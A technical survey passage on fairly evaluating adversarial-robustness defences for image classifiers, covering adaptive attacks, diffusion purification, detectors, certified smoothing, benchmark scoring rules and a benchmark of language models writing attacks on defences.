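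The stronger reply is that the detector is part of the defence, so it must be tested against an attacker who knows about it. Lorenz and colleagues report no attack that tries to evade their detector. Kurakin and colleagues had already warned that detection works only while the attacker is unaware of the detector or the attack is weak. Otherwise the attacker can look for a picture that fools both the network and the detector. Carlini's complaint about DEEPSEC applies here too, since the attacks in this test were not adapted to the defence.

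The budget of 8/255 is also a maximum, so the test already allows subtler changes. Lorenz and colleagues tried AutoAttack with smaller budgets and found it still less successful than the other attacks once the detector was in place. But they kept the same attack, which was not designed to avoid leaving traces.

This reply does not answer their other concern. A network's robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 may be a poor guide to its robustness on large photographs, and RobustBench itself uses half that budget for ImageNet. Croce and colleagues warn that a high place in their ranking does not guarantee safety in real use. A detector that withstood attackers who knew about it would also offer protection, but the current scoring rule could not credit it.

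### Who gains from entering?

A developer also needs a reason to enter a shared test. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that research on AI security rewards attacks more than defences. An attack paper needs only one case in which a system fails, perhaps under favourable conditions. Zhang calls claims for defences "implicitly universal" because readers expect a defence to work across models and data sets and against attackers who adapt to it, without much loss of accuracy or speed.

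Much of this follows from the definition of robust accuracy. One successful attack refutes the claim that a network is robust on a picture, but no number of failed attacks proves it. No change in academic culture would remove that difference, but publication habits can add to it, and Zhang tries to measure their effect by counting papers.

Zhang found 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers in the reference lists of 16 review papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Another set of surveys gave an average ratio of 2.15. These figures depend heavily on which reviews are sampled. With duplicates included, the 16 lists give a ratio of 1.40. Removing one review of black-box attacks, which cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, lowers this to 1.10. Removing instead a review of certified robustness, which cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, raises it to 1.92. The count is therefore weak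 evidence of how large the imbalance is, or even that it exists across the whole field.

Zhang does not discuss shared benchmarks, but the argument extends to them easily. A developer who publishes only a private test keeps that score. Entering RobustBench is mostly a risk for a defence with a flattering published score, because it gives the network to people who may find a better attack, and the best known result listed there can only go down.

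Participation has nevertheless been good at times. The 2017 contest attracted more defences than untargeted attacks, and RobustBench's four ℓp rankings grew from 101 entries to 186. A prize or a visible place in a ranking seems to outweigh the risk for developers who expect to do well. But RobustML ran short of outside evaluations, even though Zhang says the field rewards attacks. Breaking an obscure defence may earn too little credit to be worth several weeks of work. Even with better incentives for developers, most randomised, purifying or rejecting defences would still be left out, because RobustBench has no ranking that they could enter.

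## How can defences that alter, randomise or reject inputs be tested fairly?

RobustBench excludes most of these defences because a fixed attack can fail on them for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a missing or random gradient. To find out how robust such a defence is, an evaluator has to study how it works and write an attack specifically for it, called an adaptive attack.

Adaptive attacks are tailored to each defence, so two defences no longer face the same test, and one may score higher only because its attacker had less time or fewer ideas. Evaluators can still hold constant the pictures, the budget, the definition of success and the attacker's knowledge. For randomised defences, they need to define that knowledge carefully. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, let the attacker know everything about a defence, including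 the distribution of its random values, but not the values that will be drawn in a given run.

### Repairing the gradient

Athalye and colleagues introduced a standard tool for steps without a usable gradient, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Let g be the step that cleans the picture and f the network behind it. In many defences g returns something close to its input. The attacker runs the real defence forwards, but treats g as if it did nothing when calculating the gradient at a picture x̂:

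∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).

Suppose a picture has a single colour value, 0.54, and the network classifies it correctly as long as it receives a value below 0.55. The defence rounds the value to the nearest tenth, so the network receives 0.5, and the rounding makes the true gradient zero. With BPDA, the attacker calculates how the loss would change at 0.5 without the rounding, finds that larger values increase the loss, and raises the original value by the full 8/255, to about 0.571. The defence rounds this to 0.6, and the network misclassifies the picture.

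If g changes the picture too much for this to work, the attacker can replace g with another smooth function that resembles it. Athalye and colleagues found that the replacement should be used only to calculate the gradient, because attacks that also used it in the forward pass were much weaker or failed completely. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong, so BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack.

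The other standard tool, expectation over transformation (EOT), deals with randomness. If a defence applies a random transformation t to the picture, the gradient from a single run describes only that run. The attacker therefore averages over n runs:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

Averaging the gradient over n runs mostly cancels the parts that differ between runs, leaving a direction that weakens the defence on average. Each attack step takes n times as much computation, which tempts evaluators to choose a small n.

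Defences that search for a suitable clean picture are also hard to test, because gradients through a long search tend to vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues avoid computing gradients through the search by writing the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the search would leave unchanged, and then attacking z.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye and colleagues tried these tools on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, four of the seven kept between 0% and 9% accuracy when tested without any adversarial training their developers had added. Mądry and colleagues' network, one of the two defences without masked gradients, kept 47% at the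 same budget. The other, a related form of adversarial training, kept 15% at about half that budget. The partly broken defence was tested on MNIST and kept 55%.

Developers responded by testing their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defence papers did this in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and, using only well-known techniques, reduced the accuracy of each to well below the published figure.

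They had chosen defences to illustrate different ideas, so 13 out of 13 does not measure the failure rate of all defences. But they report every defence they initially selected, and all 13 had passed peer review. Most of the original tests were called adaptive, but developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

Tramèr and colleagues also found attacks that used losses that did not measure the attacker's success. Even the image with the highest loss could still be classified correctly, so running such an attack for more steps would not fix it. Their own attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced. Where possible, they attacked the whole defence at once. Otherwise, they targeted the one or two components it relied on most. They made an attack more complicated only if plain gradient steps failed. Several of the defences were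 reported to add robustness when combined with adversarial training, but many such combinations turned out less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak.

### The case of diffusion purification

Since then, the main test case has been purification with diffusion models. The defence first adds random noise to the picture,

x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

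where α shrinks as the noising time t* grows. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise is supposed to drown out the attacker's small changes, and the model is supposed to restore the rest. Too much noise erases the object itself.

The best-known version is DiffPure, by Nie and colleagues (2022). *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives its original result as 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would have beaten every network in the RobustBench ranking of March 2021. But nobody had calculated the gradient exactly. Denoising takes dozens of passes through a large network, and storing them all to compute an exact gradient can require more memory than a graphics card has. DiffPure's developers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation numerically, so the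 gradient is only as accurate as the solver. Other groups used BPDA.

Lee and Kim (2023) found a better approximation in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, and the gradient of this shorter process fits in memory. They ran PGD for 200 steps on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255, averaging over 20 random draws at each step for the randomised defences. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent. "Direct gradient" means the gradient of the defence itself or of its shortened version.

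| Defence | Earlier method | Accuracy with earlier method | Accuracy with direct gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | BPDA | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18 | 0.00 |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76 | 49.28 |

The last two defences do not use diffusion, and the SODEF figures come from AutoAttack. SODEF's result is the oddest because adding the defence made the system less robust than the classifier alone, which had 53.69% accuracy without purification. The earlier gradient method had shown an improvement.

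BPDA did badly because its usual stand-in for the purifier is accurate only if the purifier hardly changes the picture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares several purifiers on clean pictures and finds that blurring and JPEG compression change them little, whereas diffusion models make large structured changes.

AutoAttack was also the weaker attack here. With the better gradients, it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 63.60%, while PGD with averaged draws (EOT) reduced it to 46.84%. The gap was only about two points at the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for testing purifiers. *ADBM* (2024) confirms their main figure, reporting 45.83% for DiffPure with full gradients and many draws.

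The remaining 46% may not come from cleaning the picture at all. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random draws as well and found that the purifiers could no longer remove the perturbation effectively. It concludes that randomness provides most of the robustness, by hiding which direction to attack. If that is right, the score depends heavily on how many draws the attacker gets.

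### One draw, ten draws or a vote

Suppose a randomised defence misclassifies an altered picture with probability q on each run, always as the same wrong class. The defence is right on a single run with probability 1 − q, and on all N runs with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. A majority vote over several runs gives a third probability of being right.

| Chance of error per run | Right on one run | Right on all ten runs | Right by majority of eleven |
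|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 10.7% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 40% | 0.01% | 24.7% |

A paper could report 80%, 11% or 99% for the same defence and the same picture, and the appropriate score depends on how people use the system. An attacker who can send a spam picture repeatedly needs only one success. If the system purifies once and the attacker has one attempt, the single-run figure is right, although estimating it from one run per picture adds noise. Voting is a different defence, and with a diffusion model each extra vote takes a lot of computation.

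Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, propose reporting both the average and the worst result over ten draws. With Aᵢⱼ = 1 if draw i misclassifies picture j, and S pictures,

average robustness = 1 − (1 / (N·S)) · Σᵢ,ⱼ Aᵢⱼ,

worst-case robustness = 1 − (1/S) · Σⱼ maxᵢ Aᵢⱼ.

These worst-of-ten scores should be compared with the same measure on unaltered pictures. DiffPure classified unaltered pictures correctly 90.98% of the time on average, but it classified only 76.56% of them correctly on all ten draws. Counting only the worst of ten draws therefore lowers its accuracy by more than 14 points even without an attacker.

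Wang, Fu and colleagues also doubt that EOT is the best attack. If moving an input right fools half of the random draws and moving it left fools the other half, the average gradient is close to zero, even though an attacker could succeed on one half by ignoring the other. Their attack, DiffHammer, estimates which draws share a weakness and gives those more weight.

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, blame the gradient code instead. They found faults in every earlier implementation they examined. Some used too few draws, some evaluated the model at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes because of rounding, and none handled guidance properly. Guidance, which GDMP uses, steers the denoising towards the original picture, which gives the attacker another way to influence the output. The next table compares robust accuracy, in per cent, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.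 Lee and Kim used a WRN-28-10 classifier and the others used a WRN-70-16.

| Evaluation | Attack | Draws and scoring | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | PGD, shortened process | One | 46.84 | 24.06 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | PGD | Average of ten | 52.73 | 49.41 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average of ten | 42.54 | 41.64 |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | DiffHammer | Worst of ten | 22.66 | 27.54 |
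| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Worst of ten | 17.19 | 7.03 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | Majority of ten | 39.45 | 16.80 |

GDMP's accuracy was lower on one draw under Lee and Kim's older attack than on the worst of ten draws under DiffHammer. Differences in classifiers and purification settings may account for some of this, but errors in the gradient would also explain it. *DiffBreak*'s table of earlier results swaps the PGD figures for DiffPure and GDMP. With those figures switched back, the corrected attack lowered worst-of-ten accuracy from 31.05% to 17.19% for DiffPure and from 36.91% to 7.03% for GDMP.

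Better gradients may not fully explain these drops. Kassis and colleagues check ten draws at each of up to 100 attack steps and stop at the first error, so a picture can face up to 1,000 draws. If a picture has a 1% chance of error per draw, it fails within ten draws about 10% of the time and within 1,000 almost always, even if the attack has no effect. A fair baseline would give unaltered pictures the same 1,000 draws. The paper's clean accuracy of 89.06% is very unlikely to be that baseline, since Wang, Fu and colleagues found 76.56% after only ten draws.

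Two other results avoid most of this problem. When Kassis and colleagues tested only the final picture, with 20 fresh draws and a WRN-28-10, DiffPure kept 30.86% and GDMP 10.55%. The majority vote is also much less likely to change by chance. It seems fair to say that DiffPure's robustness to a single attempt is at most about 45%, that a vote does not raise it, and that attackers who try repeatedly succeed considerably more often.

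The dispute over DiffHammer's weighting is still open. With corrected gradients and majority voting, DiffHammer did no better than the plain attack on DiffPure and clearly worse on GDMP. Under the worst-of-ten score, DiffPure's accuracy was 10.16% against DiffHammer and 17.19% against the plain attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences of this kind to chance, but this one amounts to 18 of 256 pictures, and DiffHammer is designed to find a few random draws in which the defence is weak.

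The most extreme correction was to MimicDiffusion, a defence that starts from pure noise and uses the input image only as guidance. Its developers reported 92.67% robust accuracy, but their code did not compute the gradient through the guidance, the only path by which an attacker could affect the output. With that gradient included, robust accuracy was 25.78% when each prediction was decided by a vote over 128 random draws.

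*DiffBreak* also claims to reduce the robust accuracy of purification to roughly 0%, but under a different threat model. Its attack makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels and limits them with LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity, instead of a norm. Under majority voting, DiffPure kept about 3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not help (0.78%), so the attack is hardly evidence that purification is worse than adversarial training. *TARO* (2026) presents a newer purifier that stays far more robust under this attack, while older ones score 0.0%. The result needs outside confirmation because the purifier's developers ran the test themselves and averaged 20 draws per gradient, whereas *DiffBreak* used 128.

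At 8/255, the comparison with adversarial training is clearer than it would be from RobustBench alone. The WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained on generated pictures kept 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 39.45% for DiffPure with a vote, placed in front of the same architecture. Both methods use a diffusion model, the first during training and DiffPure at test time. Wang, Fu and colleagues also placed three purifiers in front of adversarially trained classifiers. Adding DiffPure to a TRADES network lowered its accuracy from 53.1% to about 49% on average, and to 34% on the worst of ten draws.

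### Scoring a detector

A detector adds a third possible outcome, refusal, so a single accuracy figure is not enough. Readers need the detection rate (the share of successful adversarial examples that it refuses), the false-positive rate (the share of clean pictures that it refuses) and an accuracy that takes refusals into account. One reasonable definition counts a picture as robust if

- the defence accepts the unaltered picture and labels it correctly, and
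- no allowed change produces a picture that the defence accepts and labels wrongly.

Suppose a defence refuses 50 of 1,000 clean pictures, a false-positive rate of 5%, and labels 900 of the rest correctly. An attacker who ignores the detector fools the network on 700 of those 900, but the detector refuses 630 of the 700, a detection rate of 90%. Only 70 pictures get through, which suggests a robust accuracy of 83%. If the attacker instead looks for changes that fool the network and the detector together, and finds them for 400 of the 900, robust accuracy with rejection is at most 50%.

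Attacking both parts together is awkward, because a step that fools the network may alert the detector. Tramèr and colleagues often avoid the conflict by choosing an ordinary picture of another class and altering the input until some inner layer of the network responds to both in the same way. A detector that relies on those inner values then has little to go on. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) works on the gradients instead. If g_f is the gradient that fools the classifier and g_d the gradient of the detector's score, the attacker can follow

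g′ = g_f − ((g_f · g_d) / (g_d · g_d)) · g_d,

which leaves the detector's score unchanged for a small enough step.

Detectors usually have an adjustable threshold. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean pictures, so detection rates are comparable only at the same false-positive rate. The rarer attacks are, the lower that rate must be. If one picture in 10,000 is adversarial, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and rejects 1% of clean pictures raises about 111 false alarms for every attack it catches.

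An attacker who only wants the system to stop working can succeed by making it refuse ordinary pictures. But the definition above counts a refused adversarial picture as a success for the defence, which makes sense if a person can look at the picture instead. If this kind of attack is a threat, evaluators should separately report the share of pictures that an attacker can get refused by making an allowed change.

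### Certificates from random noise

Randomness can also provide a proof. Randomised smoothing takes any classifier f and builds a new one that returns the class f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ covers the picture. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no change with an ℓ2 length below

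R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, for example 97.7% into 2. If we know only p_A, we can assume the worst case p_B = 1 − p_A, and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with R of at least r.

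With σ = 0.25, certifying the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 requires p_A to be about 97.7%. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate a lower limit from samples. If ten noisy copies all receive the same label, evaluators can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is above 50.1%, which gives a radius close to zero. Certifying a radius of 0.5 takes about 300 unanimous copies, or more if a few disagree. Even 100,000 unanimous copies certify no more than about 3.8σ, or 0.95 in this case.

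Smoothing can also use a diffusion model to denoise each copy before classification. Kassis and colleagues leave such certified purifiers out of their tests because the guarantees cover only small ℓ2 changes and need thousands of samples per picture. This is a fair objection to using these purifiers in practice. However, better gradients can't lower a correct certificate, whereas they cut DiffPure's original score by a third or more.

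Suppose defence C has a certified accuracy of 60% and a clean accuracy of 80%, while defence E has 70% accuracy under attack and a clean accuracy of 90%. C's true robust accuracy lies between 60% and 80%, and E's lies between 0% and 70%, so E may be better by up to 10 points, or C by up to 80. This kind of comparison cannot show that E is more robust, but it would show that C is if a stronger attack brought E's accuracy below 60% on the same pictures and under the same threat model.

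The norms usually differ too. To cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, a smoothing certificate would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, nearly twice the 0.95 that 100,000 samples can certify with σ = 0.25. More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The simplest remedy is to attack both defences with the same norm and budget, and to report the certificate next to the certified defence's result.

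### Can a program write the attack?

All this takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They meant by a fixed procedure, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. A language model that can read code and write programs might do better, and Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test this.

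Selection for the benchmark began with 612,495 papers, of which 211 clearly described a defence with public code. Most of these defences still would not run after several hours of work on each. The benchmark contains the 51 implementations that did, from 46 papers, and 24 defences from a self-study course, whose developers rewrote real methods to make them easy to analyse. The language model receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return altered versions of the pictures. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy drops below half its clean accuracy.

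General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then divided the work into four steps: run the defence on a picture, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend this to PGD. With this help, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 18 of the 24 course defences. The paper gives the model's success rate on the 51 real defences as 13%, but elsewhere the text gives 6 successes and a figure caption gives 9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the course defences and 11 of the real ones.

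The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the course defences and 30% of the real ones. The best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. The project's public record of attacks, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and there seem to be no scores for models released in 2026. Language models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

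Much of the difficulty was in the software. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran 31 of the 51 real defences in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and got FGSM to work on 13 and PGD on 11. It lost the most defences at the first step. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that this version does not have. But some failures concerned the attack itself. Claude never repaired masked gradients that pointed in a useless direction, which is the main thing an adaptive attack has to do.

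A perfect attacker would not score 100% on this benchmark. Mądry and colleagues' network has about 87% clean accuracy and kept 44.04% under AutoAttack, slightly more than half its clean accuracy. If that figure is close to the network's true robust accuracy, no attack could meet the benchmark's criterion on it. The exact ceiling is unknown, but it may not be far below 100%, because Carlini and colleagues included only a few adversarially trained networks.

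Automated attacks by AI agents are already cheap enough to serve as a first check. With the models of early 2025, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, and anyone can verify a success by running the altered pictures through the defence. A failed attempt is much less informative, because the agents also fail on many defences that human experts have broken.

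## What would a unified evaluation have to specify?

Nearly every choice described so far can favour one defence over another, so a fair comparison needs rules that everybody accepts before seeing the results. The rules have to cover the threat models, the scores, the test images, the networks and their training, the attacks, the computing time, the release of code and weights, and the correction of mistakes. RobustBench settles several of these, but it leaves training to the developers and depends largely on volunteers for attacks that go beyond AutoAttack.

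### Threat models

The choice of threat models matters most, because it can determine which defence scores highest. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) reports results for networks that were each trained against one kind of change and then tested against twelve. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three of these networks. The StAdv attack moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

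| Trained against | Clean | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | StAdv | Mean of all twelve | All twelve together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 90.04 | 83.95 | 7.57 | 5.27 | 46.03 | 0.51 |
| ℓ∞ | 84.51 | 81.71 | 58.39 | 43.49 | 61.67 | 13.20 |
| StAdv | 83.31 | 77.58 | 1.45 | 69.81 | 45.25 | 1.04 |

Each network ranks first against the attack it was trained against. A benchmark that used only StAdv would put the StAdv-trained network 26 points ahead of the next best, even though an ℓ∞ attack can fool that network on almost every image.

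Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, had already shown how much depends on this choice. They tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack: three with norm limits, one that shifts colours, two that distort shapes, two based on JPEG compression, and one limited by LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. They ran each attack at 20 strengths, for 180 tests per network.

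Some attacks are much harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each defence with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained against that particular attack. For an attack P, their competitiveness ratio is

CR(P) = 100 · (accuracy of the defence under P) / (accuracy of the specialist under P).

They ranked the defences once by the mean of this ratio over all attacks and once by its lowest value. The best mean was 67.76 and the best lowest value was 3.30. The top three defences by lowest value ranked fourth to sixth by mean.

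Dai and colleagues conclude that in the worst case every network does worse than random guessing. The arithmetic is right, since the highest worst-case score is 3.3% of the specialist's accuracy, which is at most 3.3% of pictures, and guessing gets 10% right. The specialist was about thirty times as accurate under the same attack, so impossibly large changes to the pictures can't explain the result. However, a network that gave every picture the same label would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10 under any attack, and would lead the worst-case ranking with a score of at least 10. The entry rules would exclude it only because its gradients are zero. An evaluation should therefore report clean accuracy beside the worst-case score. Clean accuracy is about 72% for the three worst-case leaders and between 81% and 92% for the three leaders by mean.

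A unified evaluation also has to specify the perturbation budget, because changing it can change the ranking even within one norm. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, varied the budget for 20 CIFAR-10 defences under ℓ2, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places under ℓ∞. They show only one pair of defences whose order under ℓ∞ reverses above the usual budget, so much of the movement on ImageNet may come from smaller budgets, where clean accuracy counts for more.

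A unified evaluation could name a few threat models and rank the defences separately under each. For each threat model, it would specify the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. It should also define what counts as an image. In *ROBIC*, Maho, Bonnet and colleagues (2021) measure changes on the 0–255 scale and round every altered image to whole values. They point out that most papers instead measure the change after the network has rescaled its input, to a range that differs between networks, and accept altered images with fractional colour values that ordinary image files don't store.

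Each additional threat model adds computing time. Croce and colleagues report that AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics card for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10. Testing a second norm roughly doubles that. Dai and colleagues had to drop two of AutoAttack's four attacks to make 60 norm-limited tests per network feasible, and they still covered only CIFAR-10.

### Scores

Within one threat model, organisers can combine the attacks picture by picture, as AutoAttack does. Across threat models, the rules must specify how to combine the results. Suppose defence A keeps 70%, 60% and 10% accuracy under three attacks, and defence B keeps 55%, 50% and 30%. A has the higher mean (46.7% against 45%), but B has the higher minimum (30% against 10%). The mean is appropriate if the three attacks occur at random and equally often, and the minimum if the attacker knows which attack works best against the defence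 but must use the same one on every picture.

An attacker who can pick a new attack for each picture may do better still. Depending on how much the attacks' successes overlap, accuracy against all three together could be anywhere from 0% to 10% for A and from 0% to 30% for B. If the first two attacks on A succeed only on pictures where the third also succeeds, A keeps its 10%. If the first attack on B succeeds on 25 of the 30 pictures in every hundred where the third fails, B keeps at most 5%, and A is ahead again. The three percentages for each defence are not enough to determine which is more accurate against such an attacker, so the rules have to require results for every picture.

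The effect is large in practice. In the tests of twelve attacks above, the ℓ∞ network was at least 30.75% accurate under each attack alone, but it classified only 13.2% of pictures correctly under every one of the twelve.

Several groups have proposed a single number that avoids choosing one budget or one attack. The table compares them with the simpler summaries.

| Summary | What it measures | Main weakness |
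|---|---|---|
| Mean over attacks | Accuracy if attacks arrive at random | Good results elsewhere can hide a complete failure |
| Minimum over attacks | Accuracy under the most damaging single attack | Ignores an attacker who switches between pictures |
| Joint accuracy | Share of pictures that survive every attack | Can only fall as organisers add attacks |
| Competitiveness ratio | Accuracy relative to specialists | Depends on how good the specialists are |
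| Half-distortion | Size of change that halves the accuracy | Ignores clean accuracy |
| Defense Optimality Index | Area under the robustness curve | Counts budgets that may not matter |

The half-distortion comes from Maho and colleagues. They measure a change by its root mean square D, so moving every colour value by one step of the 0–255 scale gives D = 1. For 16 networks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, accuracy under attack fell almost exactly exponentially as D grew:

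η(D) = η(0) · e^(−λD), which gives a half-distortion of D½ = ln 2 / λ.

Here η(0) is the clean accuracy and λ sets the rate of decline. The paper reports one value for a white-box attack and one for a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | D½, white-box | D½, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 77.9 | 0.10 | 2.77 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 60.8 | 2.56 | 9.88 |
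| AlexNet | 56.8 | 0.19 | 2.17 |
| SEResNeXt-50 | 85.9 | 0.12 | 5.01 |

At D = 1, the formula predicts about 46% accuracy for the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and less than 0.1% for the ordinary one, so the measure easily distinguishes a defended network from an undefended one. AlexNet looks more robust than SEResNeXt-50 to the white-box attack but less robust to the black-box attack, which is a good reason to report the two results separately.

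The half-distortion has two serious problems as a basis for ranking defences. A network that always gives the same answer never loses half its accuracy, so its half-distortion is infinite. Each value also comes from a single attack. Maho and colleagues chose their white-box attack because it reached the same result as PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack in fewer steps, but they checked this on an ordinary EfficientNet. That check doesn't show whether the same is true for defences with masked gradients, and only two of their 16 networks had adversarial training. The test is also hardly faster than RobustBench's, taking 43 seconds per ImageNet picture instead of 48.

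Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. They attack each defence to find the smallest change that fools it on each picture, then build an imaginary best defence that needs, on every picture, the largest of these changes. The index is

DOI = (area under this defence's robustness curve) / (area under the imaginary defence's curve).

The area under a robustness curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change, counting pictures the network already gets wrong as zero. The imaginary defence is the same for all entries, so a new entry can change the existing entries' scores but not their order.

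But a defence can have a higher average and still classify fewer pictures correctly under attack. Suppose an attacker needs an ℓ∞ change of 0.20 to fool one defence on two pictures out of ten, and that defence misclassifies the other eight without any attack. Fooling a second defence takes a change of 0.035 on each of the ten. The first defence has the higher average (0.04 against 0.035) and therefore the higher index, but at the usual budget of 8/255 it classifies only two pictures correctly, compared with all ten for the second.

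Dai and colleagues also measure how much a defence's accuracy differs between two attacks of nearly equal difficulty, one of which it was trained against. They divide the difference in accuracy by the difference in difficulty, which can be tiny. The resulting constant ranges from 1.75 to 5,823 among the six leading entries they print, and seems too erratic to use for ranking defences.

A short list of results is better than any of these numbers alone. It should include clean accuracy, the joint accuracy under each named threat model, and the full curve for readers who care about other budgets. The benchmark may then have no overall winner, which makes it less attractive to enter and harder to cite.

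### Test pictures and sampling error

The test pictures are only a sample, so every score has a margin of error. For a share p measured on n pictures, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 70% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of sampling error is ±2.8 points on 1,000 pictures, ±1.3 on 5,000 and ±0.9 on 10,000. Croce and colleagues found the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures too many for attacks that need a lot of computation, so they drew one random sample of 5,000 and published the list. Scionis and colleagues use 1,000, which is enough to tell a defence at 70% from one at 60%, but usually not from one at 69%.

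When two defences are tested on the same pictures, a paired test is more sensitive because it uses only the pictures on which they disagree. Suppose A survives on 700 of 1,000 pictures and B on 680. Treating the scores as independent gives a difference of 2 ± 4.1 points, which is consistent with no difference at all. If A survives on 50 pictures where B fails, and B on 30 where A fails, the paired interval is 2 ± 1.7 points. Equally robust defences would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time. A split of 160 to 140 would give the same two-point difference, but it could easily be due to chance.

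Ranking the 98 entries in RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 list involves 4,753 such comparisons, one for each pair. Even if all the entries were equally robust, testing each pair with a 5% error rate would produce more than 200 false differences. Publishing groups of defences that the test cannot separate would be more accurate than publishing a strict order from 1 to 98.

Randomness in the attack matters much less. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation never exceeded 0.02 points. Randomness in training can matter far more, as the unstable runs in Pan and Yao's tests showed, and adding test images doesn't reduce it. The rules should also fix software versions. Different versions of PyTorch and its image library changed the clean accuracy of the same ImageNet network by up to 0.16 points, probably because they resize images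 differently.

Some of the test images should stay secret. Developers have had the CIFAR-10 test set for years and can choose settings that happen to suit it. A secret set costs money to collect and label, and the organisers have to run every test themselves, because a developer who receives the images can tune a defence to them.

### Networks, training and computing time

Data, network size and training length can change a score more than the defence does, so the main comparison needs to control for them. Every defence would use the same two networks, for example a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10, with the same training images and the same computation limit. Limiting epochs instead would be less fair, because one epoch takes far more computation in some methods than in others. Each developer would try the same number of settings and choose among them using held-out images. The organisers would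 then train the final version three times.

Settings that work under one threat model may hurt under another, so developers need to retune them for each threat model. Dai and colleagues trained networks against changes limited by LPIPS and tested them on many other attacks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Longer training raised the mean competitiveness ratio but lowered the worst-case ratio. Training with a million generated images raised the mean to 69.14, a record for their benchmark, while the worst-case ratio stayed about the same.

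A developer who tests ten trial settings and does three final runs on each of two networks would need 26 training runs per threat model. That is manageable for a ResNet-18 but a burden for a small group with a WRN-28-10. A common class also suits some defences badly. A purifier, for example, includes its own diffusion model, which may be larger than the classifier and may have been trained on other data.

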